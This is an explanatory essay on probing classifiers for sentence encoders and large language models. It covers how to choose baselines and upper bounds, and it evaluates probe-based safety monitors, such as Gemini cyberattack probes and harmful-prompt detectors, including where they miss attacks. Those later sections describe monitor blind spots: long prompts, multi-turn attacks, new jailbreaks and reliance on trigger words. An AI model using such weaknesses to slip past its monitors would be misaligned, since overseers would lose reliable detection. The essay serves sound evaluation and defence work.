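Two of the three architectures are bidirectional LSTMs. One uses the last hidden state as the sentence vector, and the other takes the maximum of each dimension over all words. The third is a convolutional network. Conneau and colleagues trained each architecture separately on seven tasks: translating from English into French, German or Finnish, reproducing the input, writing out its parse tree, predicting the next sentence, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The calculations below use the max-pooling LSTM trained on English–French translation.

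The probe has a small hidden layer, except on word content, where logistic regression worked better. Besides the majority class and sentence length, there are three kinds of baseline:

- Word counts. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as independent evidence, reads the words of the sentence weighted by tf-idf. This weighting gives more influence to words that are frequent in the sentence but rare elsewhere. A second version also uses pairs of neighbouring words.
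- Averaged fastText vectors. The encoders read the same vectors as their input.
- Untrained encoders. These have the same three architectures with random weights on top of the fastText vectors, so they still mix in traces of the surrounding words.

The word counts reach 77.7% on tense, even though the main verb forms in the test sentences don't appear in the training data, because other verbs in the sentence also indicate the tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. Averaged word vectors preserve this majority and reach 89.1%.

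The counts score 38.0% on odd words, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and with 10,000 test sentences this cannot be bad luck. A likely cause is the rule that no replacement word appears in more than one part of the data. A classifier that learns to flag the replacements it saw in training will flag the wrong words in the test set. A baseline below chance is a sign of such a pattern in the data, and the majority class is the better lower reference here.

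### How the upper bounds came about

Conneau and colleagues label the upper bounds as human evaluation, but they obtained them in three ways.

For sentence length and word content, they assumed 100%, because a patient person can always count the words or find the right one.

For the five tasks with parser labels, one author with linguistic training checked the parser's annotation of 200 random test sentences per task. The bound is the share of annotations that were correct, which ranges from 84% to 88%. It measures the quality of the labels rather than human performance, since nobody tried to do the tasks by hand.

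For swapped words, odd words and swapped clauses, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, judged whether 1,000 sentences were acceptable. Even a perfect judge would miss some changes. One substitution turned a "large round cork" into a "large round onion", which is no stranger than the original.

They collected at least ten judgements per sentence and kept only those from people who had rated at least ten control sentences with 90% accuracy. This left an average of 12 judgements per sentence for swapped words, 2.9 for swapped clauses and 2.5 for odd words. A larger panel might have set a higher bound for swapped clauses and odd words.

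### One encoder, three answers

These are the scores for the translation encoder and its main references, in per cent:

| Task | Majority class | Averaged vectors | Untrained encoder | Translation encoder | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Swapped words | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
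| Tree depth | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Tense | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Object number | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| Odd word | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Swapped clauses | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

On tree depth, the share of headroom recovered over the majority class is

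(51.7 − 17.9) / (84.0 − 17.9) = 33.8 / 66.1 = 51%.

Over the averaged vectors it is 14.6 / 46.9, or 31%, and over the untrained encoder it is 5.5 / 37.8, or 15%. The untrained encoder already beats the majority class by 28.3 points, so training accounts for only 5.5 of the 33.8 points. Someone who saw only the 51% might wrongly think that the encoder had learned about half of what there is to know about tree depth.

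The same calculation for all ten tasks gives these shares:

| Task | Over majority class | Over averaged vectors | Over untrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 75% | 40% | 25% |
| Word content | 58% | −396% | −272% |
| Swapped words | 49% | 49% | 11% |
| Tree depth | 51% | 31% | 15% |
| Top constituents | 97% | 87% | 83% |
| Tense | 113% | undefined | undefined |
| Subject number | 106% | 139% | 205% |
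| Object number | 107% | 139% | 157% |
| Odd word | 74% | 70% | −1% |
| Swapped clauses | 73% | 68% | 43% |

The choice of baseline matters most for odd-word detection, where the trained encoder recovers 74% of the headroom over the majority class but none over the untrained encoder. On top constituents, the share stays above 80% with every baseline, so this task gives the clearest evidence for an effect of training.

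On word content, the encoder scores 33 points below the averaged vectors. This isn't necessarily a defect. Conneau and colleagues stress that sentence vectors don't have to do well on probing tasks, which are only meant to show what the vectors contain.

The shares also depend on the probe. With logistic regression, the translation encoder scores 45.7% on tree depth and the untrained encoder 43.1%, so the share over the untrained encoder drops from 15% to 6%. On odd words, the share drops from about zero to −38%, because the change of probe lowers the translation encoder's score by 3.3 points and the untrained encoder's by only 0.3.

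### An untrained encoder that scores suspiciously well

Conneau and colleagues found the untrained encoder's 73.3% on odd words hard to explain. The averaged vectors score close to chance, and information about word order should not help, since the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence. Six of the seven trained versions of the max-pooling LSTM score about the same as the untrained one, between 73.2% and 73.6%, and the other scores 62.1%. Conneau and colleagues suggested that something in the architecture suits the task.

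They also made a preliminary comparison with the human judges. On the sentences that the judges had rated, the probe on the untrained encoder labeled 83% as modified, but only 52% were. Its accuracy on that sample was at most 69%, because at best it was right about the 52% that were modified and the 17% it labeled intact. That is lower than the 73.3% on the full test set, so the sample may have been unusual, or the two evaluations may have differed.

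Wieting and Kiela ran the same tasks on their random LSTM. It scored 49.7% on odd words, which is chance level, and 35.6% on tree depth, compared with Conneau and colleagues' 46.2%. Wieting and Kiela used different word vectors, longer sentence vectors and a linear probe. The probe cannot explain the difference on odd words, because Conneau and colleagues' untrained encoder scored 73.0% on that task, also with a linear probe.

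One possible cause is padding, the zeros that software adds to shorter sentences so that it can process several at once. If max pooling includes these zeros, they replace the true maximum wherever all the real values in a dimension are negative. A sentence's vector then depends on which other sentences are in its batch. Wieting and Kiela showed that this raised scores on tasks such as classifying reviews, where the affected sentences happened to belong mostly to one class. They did not run this check on the probing tasks, so the cause of the 73.3% is still unknown.

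Using Wieting and Kiela's 49.7% as a corrected baseline in the formula would be a mistake, because the baseline and the probe score have to come from the same pipeline. In their set-up, the trained encoder InferSent reached only 53.0% on odd words, and the translation encoder might have done no better.

A network trained on text with shuffled word order can serve as a further reference. Comparing it with a network trained on normal text shows how much of the normal network's score depends on natural word order, which a comparison with an untrained network would not show. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) compared a model trained on normal text with models trained on shuffled text. The normal model did better on two of the three syntactic tasks, but on only one of the five semantic tasks and neither of the two surface tasks.

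### Tense, where the scale breaks

On tense, the averaged vectors score 89.1% and the supposed upper bound is 85.0%, so the headroom is −4.1 points. The translation encoder beats the averaged vectors by 0.4 points, but its share is 0.4 / −4.1, or −10%. An encoder that scored only 87% would get +51%. Since a worse encoder would get a higher share, the table leaves this entry undefined.

Chance may be part of the explanation. A proportion of 85% estimated from 200 sentences has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or 2.5 points, so its 95% margin of error is about ±5 points. The parser's true accuracy could be close to 90%, just above the score of the averaged vectors.

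But even an exact figure would not be a ceiling. If 85% of the labels are correct, someone who always knew the right tense would match 85% of them. A probe learns from the parser's labels and can also match the wrong ones. Let c be the share of correct labels that the probe matches and e the share of wrong labels. Its score is

0.85c + 0.15e.

A probe that matched every correct label (c = 1) would still have to reproduce 27% of the parser's errors to reach 89.1%. A probe can do this whenever the errors follow a pattern. Answering with the most common tense in the sentence would match about 95% of the labels, ten points above the bound.

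The encoder trained to write parse trees, which learned from the same parser's output, gives stronger evidence. It exceeds the bound on four of the five tasks that use the parser's labels. On object number, it scores 95.1% against a bound of 86.5%, a difference too large to be explained by sampling error in the sample of 200. By the same calculation, its probe must reproduce at least 64% of the parser's errors. Conneau and colleagues suspect that this encoder learned to imitate the parser's mistakes, and call its high scores on these tasks "probably an artifact".

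The translation encoder never saw the parser's output, but its probe was trained on the parser's labels. The probe exceeds the bounds by 2.3 points on subject number and 2.6 on object number, both within the margin of error. For these two tasks, the data do not show whether the bound is too low or the probe has learned some of the parser's errors.

### What the ratio hides

The share of headroom is also common outside probing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) uses it for game-playing programs, with random play as the lower reference and a human expert as the upper one. For altered versions of the games, it reuses the human scores from the originals, but acknowledges that the correct method would be to test people on the altered versions. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes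 the same formula in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and notes that the upper value can be harder to determine than the lower one.

A share combines the errors of three numbers and divides them by the headroom. The smaller the headroom, the more the errors matter. Moving the upper bound by five points, the margin of error from 200 checked sentences, changes the shares over the untrained encoder as follows:

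| Task | Headroom (points) | Share | Bound 5 points lower | Bound 5 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree depth | 37.8 | 15% | 17% | 13% |
| Top constituents | 12.2 | 83% | 140% | 59% |
| Object number | 4.6 | 157% | undefined | 75% |
| Subject number | 2.2 | 205% | undefined | 63% |

The conclusion still holds for tree depth, but for subject number the same data are compatible both with an encoder that scores above the upper reference and with one that closes less than two thirds of the gap between the lower and upper references.

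If the errors are independent and small compared with the headroom, one can estimate the standard error of the share R directly. With probe score s, baseline b, upper bound u and their standard errors σ,

SE(R) ≈ √(σ_s² + (1 − R)²σ_b² + R²σ_u²) / (u − b).

The terms under the root show which estimate is more worth improving. When R is near 0, the baseline's error counts almost fully and the upper bound's error hardly counts. When R is near 1, the reverse is true. Suppose the untrained encoder's score varies between random draws with a standard deviation of one point. The standard error of the share is then about 3 percentage points for tree depth and 18 for top constituents. More random draws would help most with tree depth, and more checked labels with top constituents.

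Small denominators cause similar trouble in other ratios. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) measures how much language models' scores vary between runs. Dividing this variation by the average score inflated it about a hundred times more for scores below 0.05 than for middling ones.

Averaging shares over tasks makes the problem worse. With the untrained encoder as the lower reference, the translation encoder's average share is 29% over the nine tasks where the share is defined, but 67% when the word content task is excluded. That one task, with 11 points of headroom, more than halves the average, so it is better to show the tasks separately.

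### What to report

A reader can recalculate any ratio from the raw scores but cannot recover the scores from a ratio. A report on a probing experiment should include:

- The raw score of the probe and of every reference, in the same metric and on the same test items. Gains, error reductions and shares of headroom go beside these scores.
- The construction of each lower reference: which word vectors it uses, how many dimensions it has, how it pools them, which weights are random and how the researcher drew them. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM averaged 82.3 on ten practical tasks with one way of drawing the weights and 69.4 with another.
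- The construction of each upper reference: who or what produced it, on how many items, with how many judgements per item, and whether it measures human performance or the quality of the labels.
- The probe's design and tuning, and the amount of training and test data. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (2020) found that results can vary greatly with the classifier and the size of its training set. Logistic regression with 10,000 training sentences gave the most stable results, and the usual 100,000 seemed less stable. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) used only 1,200 sentences per class, on the grounds that the full sets are usually hundreds of times larger than significant comparisons require.
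- The number of random networks and the spread of their scores, with the number of training runs for the probe.
- An interval for every score, the upper bound included, and for any ratio calculated from them. If the interval for the headroom includes zero, leave the ratio out.

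## Choosing references for probes on large language models

Researchers who probe large language models for truthfulness, deception or harmful requests often use ready-made sets of prompts that lack the safeguards against shortcuts that Conneau and colleagues built into their tasks. These properties belong to a whole prompt or answer, so one static vector per word is no longer the obvious baseline. Developers also want to use many of these probes in practice, for example to flag dangerous requests to a chatbot, where other classifiers are an alternative.

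To find out whether a representation holds more than the text shows, researchers need to compare the probe with a classifier that takes only the text as input. Whether the probe is worth using is a separate question, and answering it requires a comparison with the other classifiers that could do the same job. A probe may easily beat word counts and still be a poor tool because a prompted language model does much better.

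### Classifiers that see only the text

As Pimentel and colleagues argued, the text contains all the information about the property that the vectors do. A text-only baseline measures how much of that information a simple classifier can find in the text. The usual choice is logistic regression on a bag of words, meaning word counts like those Conneau and colleagues used.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the majority class and a text classifier trained on the prompt. The paper reports the probe's lead over the stronger of the two. Some of its text classifiers use only features such as question length, the number of capitalised words and whether the question mentions a year, rather than the words themselves. Because the lead is calculated from the probe's best layer, a fair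 comparison needs a similar search for the best text classifier.

How much a probe adds over a bag of words depends on the property. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a bag of words reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic language and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The paper attributes this to distinctive vocabulary such as slurs and stock attack phrases. On sentiment, the bag of words reached 0.83 and a probe 0.97, since "not bad" is praise even though both words are negative.

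A baseline's score also depends on the amount of labelled data. In the same paper, a bag of words reached an AUC of 0.836 on toxicity with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. The lower figure is the right one for choosing a tool if a developer has only 500 labels, but it understates how well the words alone can predict toxicity.

A probe on the model's own embedding layer is a useful baseline alongside the bag of words. In the emotion experiment by Bollepally and colleagues, it scored 54.5%, almost exactly the same as the weighted word counts. The layer-11 probe's nine-point lead therefore comes from the processing between the embedding layer and layer 11. Even with a quarter of the training examples, the layer-11 probe scored 58.7%, four points above the word counts.

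A stronger text-only baseline is a classifier trained on embeddings of the text from a separate model. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) used one to identify sentences about environmental, social or governance issues. On the social sentences, the baseline had an accuracy of 0.925 and the best probe, on Qwen-3-8B, had 0.922, a difference well within the noise. Qwen's internal vectors therefore offered no advantage over the embedding model's. This result doesn't show that keywords are enough, because an embedding model is also a neural network that captures meaning.

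An average can hide cases where a probe does no better than its baseline. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes to recognise what a model is doing at each stage of its written reasoning. Overall, the probes beat the best word-based classifier in all three models. But the word-based classifier did slightly better on one operation, breaking a problem into parts, because models tend to use stock phrases when they do this.

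### New topics and new formats

A probe and a bag-of-words classifier can both score high on a dataset because its two classes differ in style. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) paired collections of harmful prompts with collections of ordinary ones and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. A naive Bayes classifier using short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%.

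The probes generalised poorly to new collections. They detected at most 31% of the harmful prompts in one and 43% in another, and some detected almost none. But they correctly classified 79% to 95% of the ordinary prompts from a new source, so they tended to label unfamiliar prompts as harmless.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to 83% to 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes relied on the form of the instructions and on trigger words.

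The first result is good evidence for that conclusion. The second is weaker, because all the rephrased prompts were harmless, so a probe that treats unfamiliar prompts as harmless would classify them correctly anyway. Rephrasing the harmful originals too would have shown whether the probe was doing this. Both results show only that probes trained on these collections did not need information about harm, which the vectors may still contain.

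A better test uses prompts whose words do not give away the label. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos always tested the probes on types of prompt missing from their training data. A further test used OR-Bench, an independent set of 1,319 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 655 toxic ones.

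The best text-only classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on OR-Bench.

| Probed model | Probe on XSTest | Lead over text | Probe on OR-Bench | Lead over text | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 42% |
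| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 29% |

On XSTest, all four probes clearly outperformed the text classifier. On OR-Bench, most of that lead disappeared for three of the models, and for Llama the margins of error overlap. The largest model's probe kept its full lead, but one model is too few to attribute this to size. The same probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they partly detect whether a prompt sounds harmful.

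AUC doesn't depend on where the developer sets the threshold for raising an alarm, so it also doesn't measure whether a threshold chosen on one dataset works on another. Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, and the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

The format of a dataset can reveal the label through features that a bag of words misses. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, in which the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Their probes used the vector of the last token, so they could detect this difference without any information about style. Word counts usually leave out punctuation, so the right baseline here would be a classifier that uses only the last character.

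### A new kind of probe against an ordinary one

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly asked whether sparse autoencoders make better probes. Their sparse probe is a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activity differs most between the two classes. Ordinary methods, such as logistic regression and small neural networks, use the model's vectors directly. The researchers compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma-2-9B.

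With so many methods and tasks, a new method will sometimes score best by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose a method for each task as a developer would, by taking the one with the best validation score. They did this with and without sparse probes among the candidates, and compared the test scores. They picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including sparse probes slightly lowered the average test score. Sparse probes didn't help with scarce data or uneven classes either.

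An earlier report from Anthropic had found a small advantage for sparse probes. It had combined features from all the tokens of a text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they combined all tokens too, the sparse probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still saw only the last token, so Kantamneni and colleagues gave them access to the whole text as well, with an attention probe:

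score = Σ_t a_t (v · x_t), where a_t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ_s exp(q · x_s).

Here x_t is the vector of token t. The learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what that token contributes to the score. Adding this probe to the ordinary methods reduced the sparse probes' win rate to 8.7%. More than half of their apparent wins had occurred because the baseline used less of the text.

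### Prompted and fine-tuned classifiers as references

A developer who wants to monitor a chatbot can also ask a language model whether a prompt is dangerous, or fine-tune one to decide. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared both options with probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The task was to recognise conversations in which the model's actions or answers could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice.

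The prompted classifiers worked by giving a model the conversation and comparing the probabilities of two continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes. The fine-tuned classifiers were made by replacing a model's output layer with a linear classifier and training the whole network. The probes and the fine-tuned models were trained on artificial conversations and tested on data from other sources.

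The best probes had about the same AUC as prompted or fine-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used roughly a millionth of the compute. This saving assumes that the chatbot is already running, so its vectors take no extra compute. The largest prompted models had a higher AUC.

The probe also did worse when false alarms must be rare. When each flagged 1% of harmless conversations, the probe detected 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model detected 55%. If 100 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would find 43 of them and the language model 55, and each would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

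Adding 32 labelled examples from the test sources to the training data improved the probes considerably, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted model. This is useful to a developer who has such labels. However, the prompted model received none of these examples, so a fair comparison would include them in its prompt or use them to fine-tune it.

The labels may favour language models. GPT-4o assigned them, and another language model may agree with it partly because the two judge cases similarly. McKenzie and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that people mostly agreed with the labels, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

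### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google uses probes in Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It compares these probes with three Gemini models prompted to make the same decision.

The selected probe computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest as its score, so an attack hidden in a very long prompt still affects the result. The simplest probe averages a linear score over all tokens. The table gives the rates of false alarms on harmless prompts and missed attacks on harmful ones, in per cent.

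| Classifier | Overall error | False alarms: ordinary short prompts | False alarms: harmless security questions | Missed: short attacks | Missed: attacks in long prompts | Missed: attacks over several turns | Missed: new jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.3 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 33.9 |
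| Selected probe | 2.64 | 0.7 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71 | 0.7 | 25.5 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 41.8 |
| Linear probe, averaged | 6.18 | 1.1 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 |

The selected probe's overall error is close to that of Flash and Pro and lower than Flash Lite's, at less than a ten-thousandth of the language models' cost. Compared with Flash, it misses half as many attacks in long prompts but about twice as many that unfold over several turns or use new jailbreaks. On ordinary short prompts, its false positive rate of 0.7% would mean 7,000 false alarms per million, compared with 3,000 for Flash.

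The overall error weights each kind of mistake differently. Kramár and colleagues give a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 2 to those on harmless security questions, and 5 to missed attacks. However, the published totals match the individual error rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2. With a weight of 5, the totals would be about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe. The order of the five classifiers would stay the same, but the gap between these two would nearly double.

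The linear probe may be a weaker reference than it should be. On public datasets, the linear probe from the same training set-up had a median AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression on the same tasks. Kramár and colleagues attribute this gap to settings tuned for larger probes, and used the logistic regression as the linear reference for those datasets. Poor tuning may also have raised the 6.18% in the table. It probably doesn't explain the 99.1% of attacks missed in long prompts, where averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens dilutes the signal from a short passage.

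A well-tuned linear probe can leave little room for improvement. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.93 and the attention probe 0.94. The gap was larger on everyday moral judgements, where the AUCs were 0.83 and 0.94.

Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by combining the two kinds of classifier. They used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Flash. A cheaper version of the combination still had a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. But the margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers produced the curves for these results by trying many thresholds on the test data, which may make the combination look slightly better than it is.

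### Predicting DeepSeek-R1's final answer

Some probes predict what the model itself will do next. DeepSeek-R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict its final answer from the vectors of an unfinished response. They used questions from MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test with four options, and labelled each response with R1's final answer, whether or not it was correct. They averaged accuracy over all positions in a response and then over the test questions.

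| Probe | Accuracy | Lead of the attention probe | What the lead supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 87.98% | | |
| Linear probe | 31.85% | 56 points | Combining many tokens recovers an answer that this linear probe does not find in one |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | 28.24% | 60 points | The score depends on a real link between the vectors and the answers |

Boppana and colleagues take the linear probe's failure to mean that R1 does not store its answer in every token's vector. That is plausible, but both probes used training settings chosen in a search on the attention probe. The attention probe's accuracy in that search ranged from 25.5% to 88%, depending mostly on the learning rate, so the linear probe should have had its own search. A linear probe on the average of all the vectors would also help by showing how much of the attention probe's lead comes from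 access to more tokens and how much from learning which ones matter.

The score with random labels is about the 28% that the paper gives for guessing. This rules out uneven answer frequencies and a faulty test set as explanations for the 88%. The comparison can't establish Boppana and colleagues' further conclusion that the attention probe reads out R1's answer instead of working it out itself. The test questions are new, so learning random labels for the training questions wouldn't help even a powerful probe answer them. Hewitt and Liang's control task can reveal memorisation because words from the training data recur in the test data.

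The most important missing baseline is a text-only classifier trained on the same questions, partial responses and labels. Late in a response, the reasoning often nearly states the answer. Early on, a capable language model could solve the question itself and would often match R1's answer because both are right. Questions that R1 gets wrong would be the most informative test, because a model that solved them correctly would mispredict R1's answer.

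Boppana and colleagues did use one text-only reference, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave it the question and R1's partial reasoning and asked which answer R1 was heading for. Early in the response, Gemini was far less accurate than the probe. But they had told it not to solve the question and to make no prediction until the reasoning clearly favoured an option. The result therefore supports the claim that R1's reasoning does not yet state its choice, but it doesn't show that the choice can't be predicted from the text.

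Probes on R1 could not predict the answer before about layer 20, even though the earlier layers already contain the words of the question. A simple weighting of individual words is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but a strong text classifier still might. An untrained network would also be a useful baseline, though it is less urgent for this claim.

*Why2Speak* (2026) compared probes with a bag-of-words classifier trained on the prompt, both predicting whether a model would decide to intervene in a situation. The probes beat the classifier only modestly before the model had reasoned, but by a wide margin afterwards. The paper concludes that the reasoning adds information about the decision. However, a fair baseline for the probes applied after the reasoning would include the written reasoning as well as the prompt, since the model may have stated its decision there.

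A test on harder questions needs its own references. Without retraining, the R1 probe scored 67.77% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which was a drop of 20 points. When Boppana and colleagues cut off R1's reasoning early and made it answer at once, R1 was also close to guessing at first and improved only gradually. R1 probably had no settled answer for the probe to find during much of the response, so the drop alone doesn't show that the probe transfers poorly.

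### Whether a stronger classifier is a skyline

The best language model in such a comparison is separate from the probed model, so it processes the text itself and may use information that the probed layer doesn't contain. Its score is therefore an unreliable skyline, because the probe's distance from it may not reflect information that the probe failed to extract. If Gemini Pro can identify an obscure attack technique that was absent from a small chatbot's training data, no probe on the chatbot can recover the missing information about that technique.

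The stronger classifier is not always an upper limit, either. In Kramár and colleagues' comparison, the larger Gemini Pro missed more attacks of every kind than Flash did, and the selected probe beat Flash in several columns. Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower error than either alone, so neither had reached the limit. McKenzie and colleagues likewise improved their probe by combining it with language models that individually performed worse than the probe, so the probe and the models must make partly different mistakes.

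An outside classifier can be at a disadvantage to a probe when the task is to predict the answer a model is about to give. Two models may answer the same question differently, and only the probed model's vectors reflect its own answer.

Forcing the model to answer early seems a better upper reference because it uses all the layers, not just one. For the full R1 on MMLU-Redux, the forced answer was right more often than the probe when the two disagreed at the start of the reasoning. But for smaller models trained to imitate R1, the probe became more accurate than the forced answer as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues suggest that this is because the interruption puts these models in an unfamiliar situation.

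For a claim about how much a layer contains, a more suitable upper reference is the strongest probe that researchers can train on the same vectors, using training data that resembles the test data. The skylines in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* are of this kind. When the aim is to choose a tool, the outside classifier is a competitor and doesn't need to be a ceiling. The relevant comparison is how many cases each catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms, and what each costs to run. On the environmental sentences in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, the best probe came within 0.6 points of a fine-tuned model. A developer who already runs the probed model might well accept that difference.
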